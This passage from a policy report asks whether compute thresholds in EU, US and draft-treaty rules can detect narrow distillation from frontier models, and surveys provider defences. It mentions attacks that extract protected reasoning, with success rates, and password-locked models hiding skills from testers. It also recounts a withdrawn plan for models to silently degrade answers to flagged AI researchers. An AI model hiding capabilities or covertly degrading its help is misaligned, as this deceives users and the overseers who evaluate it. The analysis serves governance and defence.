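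Lambert thinks the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A company with no training programme for a skill can gain a lot from a small amount of a leading model's output, for example when it moves into a new field such as research-level physics. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. SWE-smith achieved a large gain with about the same number because it taught one skill to a model that was bad at it, while DeepSeek spread its requests over several purposes and was training a model that was already strong. A campaign that is too small to matter to a general-purpose model can therefore still be large enough to teach a weaker model one skill.

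Another objection is that distillation mainly prepares a model for RL. Beren (2026), a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, makes this argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Distilled examples are a cheap way to get a student to succeed often enough for RL to start working, but Beren points out that training the student on its own successes can do this too. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with RL alone, without any examples of reasoning to start from. Beren thinks the large gains come from RL, and that the difficult part is building varied tasks and reliable ways to score them.

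Published training recipes are consistent with this. According to Interconnects, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with SFT and then RL, and Zhipu trained GLM-5 with SFT and three rounds of RL. But the order of the stages doesn't show how much each contributed, and a teacher can also help with RL. Lambert dismisses that use as involving very few samples. Anthropic's September report makes his claim less certain, since it describes Zhipu, Alibaba and Xiaomi using Claude to prepare for RL or to judge outputs. It doesn't say how many requests went to each.

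The most specific dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and the White House has made a similar accusation. DW (2026) reports that Moonshot denies K3's performance came from distillation and credits original improvements to the model's architecture. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, doesn't support the agencies' claim. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes is Zhipu's, which failed. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish.

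Chinese companies' progress may have other causes. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, suggest that the companies have more computing power than a year ago, both from Chinese chips and from foreign chips used despite export restrictions. The companies have also started to buy more training data, and have fewer customers to serve than OpenAI or Anthropic. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies keep up.

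China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the accusations have no factual or legal basis, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) summarises its response by calling them "groundless". The ministry didn't address any particular figure or campaign. It called distillation a normal practice and accused the US of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models too. American companies do this, and Interconnects notes that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. But anyone can download those models, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and its terms forbid this use.

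All the exchange counts in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also cited the campaigns in its February report to argue for export controls on AI chips. The advisory supports the general accusation but doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, and the technical details it gives are specific enough to take seriously. Even if every count is accurate, Anthropic hasn't shown how many exchanges ended up in a training set or how much any model improved because of them.

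Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates the benefit of distillation from its effect on other models. It roughly estimates that a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could narrow the gap severalfold by distilling from them, but probably couldn't close it. The data required may be modest. Epoch AI puts the training set for DeepSeek's distilled R1 students at about 4 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion in MiniMax's exchanges with Claude. The compute savings depended heavily on the skill. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute severalfold on a test of graduate-level science, but by several orders of magnitude on a mathematics benchmark.

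## Would a threshold on compute or volume notice a narrow transfer?

A narrow distillation project uses compute to pretrain the student, to generate data with the teacher, and to fine-tune the student on that data. Existing and proposed limits differ in size, in which of these uses they count, and in who must add up the total.

### What EU law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (broadly, the company that puts the model on the EU market) then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information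 three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than that. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

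The 10²³ and 10²⁵ thresholds define training compute differently. The 10²³ threshold counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so it excludes the teacher's compute. The 10²⁵ threshold counts cumulative compute, including compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, so failed attempts in rejection sampling would count too. The total also includes the pretraining of any model whose weights the developer started from, but not the training of the teacher.

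The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count toward a student's total, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Two developers can therefore train the same student on the same trajectories and report different totals, if one generated the trajectories privately and the other downloaded them. The total for a student trained on the trajectories that Ai2 and NVIDIA have released would include no compute for generating them.

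The student's provider has to make the estimate, even when the teacher belongs to someone else. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, but a customer of a closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters it has. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), points out that counting hardware doesn't work either when it belongs to another company.

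A separate rule covers people who fine-tune another company's model. They become the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the same model, this means more than a third as many tokens as in pretraining. If the original was pretrained on 23 trillion tokens, the threshold is almost 8 trillion, about 2,200 times the 3.5 billion tokens in Scale-SWE's trajectories. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original's compute use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present.

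A model kept in-house can still fall under the Act, as Andrš explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). The guidelines cover internal models that are essential to providing a service to others or that affect people's rights. But the system relies on providers to come forward, and a group that built a hacking model for its own attacks would be unlikely to do so.

### California and New York

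California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to foundation models (broadly capable models that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate training data. Developers have to work out whether their models are covered. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

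The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, had a clause on distillation. That version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. According to JD Supra, it also covered smaller models trained on such a model's output to have similar capabilities, if their compute cost more than $5 million.

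Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the distillation clause and the cost threshold, and adopted California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original clause wouldn't have covered the academic coding projects. SWE-smith's attempts cost at most about $36,000, and SERA's students cost far less. Counting the cost of pretraining the student might not have changed this. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP of training costs about $7 million. At that rate, training the 32B Qwen 2.5 Coder, which took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have cost about $3 million. The clause also required "similar capabilities", and a student that matches its teacher only at fixing bugs might not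 have qualified. The clause was better suited to a company distilling a cheaper general-purpose model.

### A draft treaty with lower limits

The lowest limits come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has three thresholds:

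- above 10²² FLOP, a training run needs approval and monitoring;
- above 10²³, further training of a model that existed before the treaty is illegal;
- above 10²⁴, any training run is illegal.

The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and RL but not a teacher generating data. Before a run above 10²² FLOP starts, the state must give an international body the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing.

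The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Running existing models would still be legal, so generating trajectories there would look much like any other permitted use.

None of these compute rules, in Europe, America or the draft, requires the teacher's provider to report how much output a customer has collected.

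### One project against every limit

Generating Scale-SWE's trajectories took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost 400 times less than 10²³ and almost 40,000 times less than 10²⁵. Counting failed attempts, repeated processing of old text and the agent runs that built the tasks might bring the total to around 4 × 10²² FLOP, still 250 times less than 10²⁵.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 32B Qwen 2.5 Coder on these trajectories. This is a tougher test of the claim than Scale-SWE's own student, which uses about a tenth as many parameters on each token. One pass through the data takes

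6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The table compares this project with each limit. It leaves out the student's pretraining, which another company carried out.

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | New compute that counts (FLOP) | Times below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 150,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁰, with private data | 11,000 |
| EU, a third of the original's compute | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 2,200 |
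| EU, if the original's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 50 |
| Draft treaty, ban on further training | 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 150 |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 15 |

The project triggers none of these rules. It comes closest to the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, which larger projects could cross. For a 32B student, that threshold corresponds to about 52 billion training tokens, counting each repeat. Eight passes through Scale-SWE's data would use a little over half of that, but four passes through the 14 billion tokens of the largest OpenThoughts set would exceed it. Inspectors would see all the training data for projects above the threshold, so the treaty would catch some of the largest narrow projects.

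Most of the others would fit on hardware that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At that speed, one pass through Scale-SWE's data would take about 12 hours. Generating the trajectories would take 5 hours at the same speed, or two days at a tenth of that speed, which is more realistic for agents.

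### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a narrow transfer escapes these limits has three premises:

1. A single skill takes little teacher output.
2. Nothing else in the project is large enough to trigger a limit.
3. The rules respond only to quantity.

If all three are true, no rule responds to the transfer.

### Does a frontier-level skill need more?

Most of the evidence for the first premise is benchmark gains by student models that remained well behind the best models. The best hacking student, for instance, solved only 7 of 40 professional puzzles. For dangerous biology, there is no good estimate of the teacher output required. So the evidence supports the first premise well for large improvements in coding and mathematics, but not for skill at the level of the best models.

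Fine-tuning a 32B student on SERA's 16,000 trajectories takes about 10²⁰ FLOP per pass. With a hundred times as much data, the run would reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and with a thousand times as much, it would reach the level at which the treaty bans further training. A rough extrapolation of SERA's trend puts the student's score at about 70% after the thousandfold increase. That run would still use only about a fifteenth of the compute needed to trigger the EU's one-third rule.

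The largest campaign Anthropic has reported, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would also stay below the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If each exchange added 900 new tokens, as in SERA's sample, and the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token (an invented figure, since Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size), generation took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. If the servers reprocessed the whole record with every request, it took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of the threshold.

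If frontier-level skill depends on RL after distillation, FLOP limits are more likely to detect the transfer. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute after pretraining. Scher and colleagues put the model's total at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so this stage took around 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the draft treaty's cap on further training. But that is only a quarter of the compute used for pretraining, so a company that did the same amount of further training on someone else's model would stay under the EU's one-third threshold.

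The first premise therefore matters less than it seems for the laws now in force. A small project would fall below their thresholds, but a distillation project hundreds of times larger probably would too. Of the thresholds discussed here, only the draft treaty's lower ones could cover the larger project but not the smaller one.

A limit on requests, by contrast, might catch a large coding project. SWE-smith's 520,000 exchanges were more than three times the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026, so a project of that size may be large enough for a provider to notice, although Anthropic may have relied on signals other than volume. The mathematics set s1.1 used only a thousand answers from its teacher, and a threshold low enough to catch a thousand requests would also flag many ordinary customers. If the teacher is an open-weight model running on the developer's own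 chips, no provider sees the requests.

### The student's pretraining

The second premise faces a serious objection. A narrow project works only because the student is already capable, and making it capable takes a great deal of compute. Pretraining a 32B model on about 23 trillion tokens takes

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is thousands of times as much compute as the fine-tuning in the example used. It is 44 times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models and more than four times the draft treaty's cap on new training runs. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, so regulators could control who makes capable student models, even if they couldn't see what happens to the models later.

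But anyone can already download strong student models. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. They concede that people can't feasibly be stopped from using such models once the weights are public. Their cap on further training is instead meant to prevent large modifications, and narrow distillation is a small one.

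EU law counts inherited pretraining towards the 10²⁵ threshold, but this makes little difference to a narrow project. The 32B student starts at 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold, and private data and fine-tuning add about 0.02%. If the student was already above 10²⁵, its original provider has the systemic-risk duties, and someone who fine-tunes it takes on those duties only by crossing the one-third threshold. Below 10²⁵, providers of free open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for the AI Office.

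Pretraining may also become harder to count as models become more efficient. Two of the small models in the Commission's annex were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training a student with 3.3 billion active parameters, like Scale-SWE's, on that much text would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. This is below the draft treaty's cap, so a state could still train such a model under supervision. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. They would restrict research into better training methods largely for this reason.

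The objection is more persuasive over the long term. If the draft treaty stopped the training of stronger models, narrow distillation could still spread a skill that some model already had, but there would be no stronger teachers or students. That would largely serve the treaty's purpose of preventing superintelligence, but it would do little to stop a dangerous skill moving from an existing closed model to an existing open one.

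### Powers that don't depend on quantity

The third premise has an exception. The Commission can designate a model that took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A student that was exceptionally good at hacking might qualify, though it's unclear from the Commission's FAQ whether one skill is enough. A narrowly distilled student would usually still count as general-purpose, because it keeps most of its other abilities.

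Designation depends on someone first discovering what the model can do, so it works best for models on the market, where outsiders can test them. It also comes after the transfer, while a compute threshold can apply before training begins.

The draft treaty also includes short-notice inspections, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Its research restrictions could extend to methods of generating training data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a technique making much better use of fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement and might appear with little warning.

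These thresholds were mostly designed to identify the most capable general models. Erben and colleagues recommend using them to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and compute is a reasonable guide to general ability at that level. A threshold can miss a student model distilled for coding and still serve that purpose, but the miss becomes a failure if a government relies on the same threshold to control the spread of a particular dangerous skill.

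### Counting reused models

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines the AI Act and a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and proposes several ways to make compute limits harder to avoid. For the order, it proposes counting fine-tuning compute toward the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% because fine-tuning improved language models' performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute.

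The proposed 15% minimum would catch a developer who keeps a model just under a limit and then continues training it on general data, but it wouldn't catch a narrow transfer. In the example with Scale-SWE's data, fine-tuning takes 0.015% of the student's pretraining compute, a thousandth of that minimum. SWE-smith's student made its large gain with even less training. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks while barely changing general ability, and their 15% figure reflects general performance.

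For distilled and otherwise reused models, they suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times. The effect would depend on which compute figure regulators multiplied by ten. Multiplying only the fine-tuning compute in the example gives 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, still far below 10²⁵. Multiplying the student's total compute, including pretraining, gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring the model under the EU's systemic-risk rules.

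The second method would heavily burden anyone who fine-tuned that student on even a small set of teacher outputs. A university group that spent $75 on 400 trajectories could face duties designed for the largest AI companies. The method would also pick out the wrong models. Scale-SWE's student, at roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, would reach only 7 × 10²⁴ after the adjustment and stay below the threshold, although it scored much higher than SWE-smith's 32B student.

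### Counting synthetic data

Erben and colleagues would count less compute than the Commission does. They would include a computation only if it directly updates the model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This would exclude ordinary trajectories, because a developer can store them and use them to train many different students. They would count distillation in which the teacher supplies its probabilities during training. They would probably also count on-policy distillation, because the teacher scores text that the current student has just written.

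Their reasons are mainly practical. It is difficult to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or which model wrote them. The compute per example also varies with how many attempts the developer discards. They acknowledge that their approach conflicts with the AI Act's recital 111, which includes synthetic data generation in the total. The Commission followed the recital for private data and made an exception for public data.

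Counting all synthetic data, public or private, would remove that inconsistency, but it still wouldn't catch Scale-SWE, whose generation compute is less than 0.01% of a 32B student's pretraining compute. It would mainly burden developers who use public datasets, because they would have to find out how other people made them. Erben and colleagues also recommend changes that would make the rules even less sensitive. Providers could skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, and the systemic-risk threshold would rise to 10²⁶. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

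One of their suggestions, letting the regulator demand details of any training technique however little compute it uses, could help with narrow transfers. They describe a later stage of training for a model called Tülu 405B that took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to the scale of the coding projects, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. Such techniques can improve specific abilities that matter for systemic risk. These requests would burden only the companies that received them, but the regulator would need to know which companies to ask.

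### Counting inference, or lowering the limit

Training compute also doesn't measure what people do with a model after training. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that a shift towards using more compute when models run could derail governance based on training thresholds. Ord mostly describes the problem, while Pistillo and Villalobos propose taking inference compute into account as a fix. They estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of compute can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

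Counting inference compute would help regulators recognise a student that becomes dangerous when it can make many attempts, much as SWE-Gym's student fixed more bugs when a verifier chose among its attempts. But the developer of an open-weight model can't know how much compute its users will spend on inference, and Erben and colleagues would exclude that compute from developer thresholds because it is spent downstream. Counting inference also wouldn't make the original transfer easier to detect, because producing a narrow dataset is a tiny share of the work the teacher does for its users.

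Governments could also lower the thresholds. To catch the fine-tuning of Scale-SWE's own student, a threshold would have to be below 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass. Sixteen H100s can do that much in a little over an hour, so a huge number of university groups, small companies and hobbyists would have to file reports. The threshold would still miss the students trained on a thousand mathematics solutions, whose fine-tuning took about 10¹⁸ FLOP per pass.

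## What can reveal or prevent a narrow transfer when volume does not?

No workable limit on compute or requests would catch a transfer of a thousand mathematics solutions. But a provider can search for patterns unusual among its customers, such as a thousand requests for olympiad solutions, all in one format. It can also make its model's answers less useful for training. Governments can test a finished student model for a dangerous skill, and states that sign a treaty can check how each other's chips are being used.

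### Requests that look alike

A single request rarely reveals distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic published an example of the prompts it had seen, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless, but the large number of similar prompts that kept arriving marked it as distillation. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists the signs: requests concentrate on one narrow ability, repeat the same structure and ask for content that suits training.

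Concentration can show in a very small sample. Suppose 2% of all requests to a model concern competition mathematics. If a customer's requests were a random sample of what people ask, the chance that 20 in a row would all be about competition mathematics is

0.02²⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁴.

A few dozen requests are therefore enough to identify a specialist, but many honest customers are specialists too. A software company that puts an agent on every bug report sends the same instructions each time, and the agent repeats the same cycle of searching, editing and testing. The company may make several attempts at each bug and keep the one that passes the tests, which looks the same from outside as rejection sampling. Someone testing a new model on SWE-bench Verified looks even more like a distiller. At 50 exchanges per attempt, one attempt at each of the benchmark's 500 issues produces 25,000 exchanges, all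 in one format and about fixing bugs in public Python projects.

These customers differ from a distiller in what they do with the records afterwards, which the provider can't see. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, similarly says in discussing trade secrets that a mass distiller mostly receives the kind of output any legitimate user could get.

Distillers are rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, 100 of which are distilling a single skill. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will flag about 1,090 accounts, and only 8% of those will be distillers. The provider then needs other evidence. According to AI News, Anthropic traced one campaign by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of a laboratory's senior staff, and compared the timing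 of another with a competitor's product plans. A small group without well-known staff or announced products would leave fewer clues of this kind.

The smallest campaign Anthropic has described publicly is DeepSeek's, with 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic's account of Zhipu's hacking data shows that Anthropic can recognise a narrow purpose, but Zhipu also sent Claude millions of other requests, which may have drawn attention first. Neither case shows that a provider would notice a project of a thousand requests.

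How quickly a provider responds also matters. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* announced on 30 September 2026 that the company had recently stopped a campaign whose earliest known activity was in the first week of July. A narrow project may need much less time. *s1* had a second set of solutions, from a new teacher, about a week after the first.

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see, because a campaign spread over several services may look ordinary on each. This would help against large campaigns, but several of the warning signs the agencies list, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, measure volume.

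### Withholding dangerous answers

A student can't imitate an exploit that the teacher never wrote, so a provider's block on dangerous answers works the same way whether a project sends ten requests or ten million.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A lightweight probe monitors the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. The system adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less often against this system than against any other approach it had tested. Zhipu's switch from Fable to less protected models is evidence that blocking can also hinder distillers.

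Much of the burden of safeguards falls on legitimate users. When the safeguards on Fable 5 flagged a question about biology, a less capable model answered it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these substitutions by about 85% in the company's tests, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Fable 5 now answers questions about how to interpret laboratory results and understand symptoms, for example.

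Blocking also works only on the traffic it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, nearly as many as in Alibaba's whole campaign. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging. Most of the exchanges may have been harmless, but the classifiers couldn't have stopped any harmful ones.

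Most of the skills people distil, such as fixing bugs and solving equations, aren't dangerous in themselves, and a provider that refused to help with them would have little left to sell. If Anthropic is right that better general reasoning also improves a student model's dangerous abilities, filters for dangerous subjects will miss that part of the transfer.

### Protecting the reasoning

For ordinary skills, a provider can make its output less useful for training a student by giving the answer but withholding the reasoning that led to it. When SERA's developers deleted the teacher's reasoning from their coding trajectories, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%.

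Services that protect reasoning may show the customer a summary. 许 (2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The protection this 8.6-point difference represents depends on the student's starting score. If the student started at 60%, the summaries would have preserved more than half of the gain, but if it started at 70%, they would have preserved less than a fifth. The 71.8% score is higher than any of the academic coding students reached in 2026.

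*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, students that saw the exact reasoning also did better than those that saw high-level summaries. OpenAI trained the students on coding and defensive security tasks, using SFT and a little RL.

Distillers have therefore tried to get models to reveal their protected reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one countermeasure. Customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request so that the model can continue. The service now checks that the rest of the conversation hasn't changed. This check applies to every developer account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models. A further check on some models prevents unrelated accounts from using one another's encrypted reasoning.

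Anthropic also runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has also charged them for the blocked requests.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that the new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more precisely, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure therefore excludes ordinary replies, and it doesn't measure how much worse the student models became.

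It is also hard to apply to a small project. A campaign that used to extract 5 billion tokens of reasoning would still get 50 to 500 million, which is more than the roughly 5 million in the thousand solutions in *s1*. But if a small project also lost 99% of what it sought, its thousand solutions would shrink to ten. A total for all distillers can't show which case is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's measurement is more useful here because it concerns single attempts. O'Shei reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If each success yielded one complete solution, collecting a thousand would take about 1,850 attempts on the older model and 500,000 on the newer one. At the lower success rate, a project that was too small for volume monitoring to detect would need enough attempts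 to be detected. The test could include only the kinds of attack that OpenAI knew about, so the success rate for new kinds may be higher.

These protections make honest work harder. An agent may send 50 requests during one task, so if errors were independent and occurred at the full 0.1% rate, about 5% of tasks would have at least one request wrongly blocked. Developers whose software shortens or rearranges long conversations must either adapt it or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. According to 许, Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and admits that doing nothing would be easier.

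O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. The first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning, so hiding it can let a faulty process run for longer. Someone supervising an agent that can delete files therefore has a good reason to want the reasoning text, which a distiller also wants.

A student can still learn from the teacher's answers, commands and edits, as the 71.8% score shows. A teacher that grades the student's attempts doesn't have to reveal any reasoning.

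### Making answers worse on purpose

Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but makes it bad training material. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) do this by adjusting the teacher's token probabilities during sampling. They report that students learn significantly less from the resulting text, while the teacher remains useful to people who only want its answers.

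The US agencies go further and recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, which would reduce what a campaign gains. Unlike a refusal, an altered answer gives the customer no sign that anything has happened.

Anthropic had tried something similar three months before the advisory, and dropped it after protests. It wrote in the documentation for its new Fable and Mythos models that they would detect requests aimed at "frontier LLM development" and give less effective help without telling the user. The measure targeted AI research in general rather than distillation specifically. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

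The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research its maker dislikes. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised in June and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user would see this happen. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, and it had expected very few false alarms.

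That reasoning and the objection both apply to distillation too. A software company under mistaken suspicion might build its product on code that the provider had deliberately made worse. A company that gets a refusal can complain or go to a competitor, but one that gets subtly bad code may not find out until something breaks. When a provider tries to catch smaller projects, it has to act on weaker evidence, so this will happen to innocent customers more often.

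The benefit is also uncertain. The agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. Interconnects points out that a teacher's unaltered answers sometimes make a student worse for unanticipated reasons, so a provider that heard of a disappointing student couldn't easily tell whether its alterations were the cause.

### Testing the student

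A test of the finished model doesn't require any knowledge of the teacher, which is an advantage when enforcing a rule about dangerous abilities. The test is less useful for enforcing a rule against distillation, because the same score could result from distillation, RL or pretraining.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat test results as a lower limit on ability, because users often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release. A failed test is even weaker evidence when the developer wants to hide a skill. Fine-tuning a model before the test often reveals hidden ability, but it recovered little in two of the password-locked models. Thorough testing therefore requires experts, computing power and access to the model's parameters, and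 testers must decide in advance which skills to look for.

Harack and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden abilities by capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest that could be seriously dangerous. Narrow distillation makes such a cap hard to set. With enough mathematical data, a 7B student did about as well as a 32B one, and a similar effect in hacking would keep lowering the size at which a model becomes dangerous.

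Testing also comes late. Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 appeared in October 2026, about two months after the model's announcement. If a test finds a dangerous skill in an open-weight model after release, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. And testers will never see a student model that its developer keeps private.

### What one state can prove to another

A treaty could let states keep running existing models but forbid them to train new ones. Each state would then want proof that the others' data centres were only answering requests. Harack and colleagues think such rules can't be verified today, but that proof could be possible within a few years if states installed special hardware in their data centres and jointly built a trusted facility to examine sensitive records.

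With that equipment, a state could prove that a particular model produced a given output from a given input, and that the chips had loaded only models on an approved list. Inspectors could rerun the model with the same random seed and check that the output matched. They could also enforce rules about content, for example by stopping a model from reasoning in forbidden ways.

Suppose an approved coding model makes 4,000 attempts at fixing bugs and answers 200,000 requests, as in the first section's example. The inspectors correctly confirm that the right model answered every request, no training took place on those chips and no answer contained anything forbidden. The customer then trains a student on the successful trajectories, using other chips, perhaps in another country. The proof covers only how the machine produced the text, so it misses training that happens after the text leaves the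 machine.

Under one proposal, a data centre could record a fingerprint of each output, so that inspectors might later recognise the text in a student's training data, possibly even after someone had edited it. The inspectors would need access to that training data and fingerprints from every capable teacher. Harack and colleagues consider it a "gargantuan and probably infeasible task" for a developer to prove the more general claim that none of its data came from another model, because that would mean tracking everything that all large models produce. They think it is more practical to assume that developers will distil, and to adjust the rules as the technique improves.

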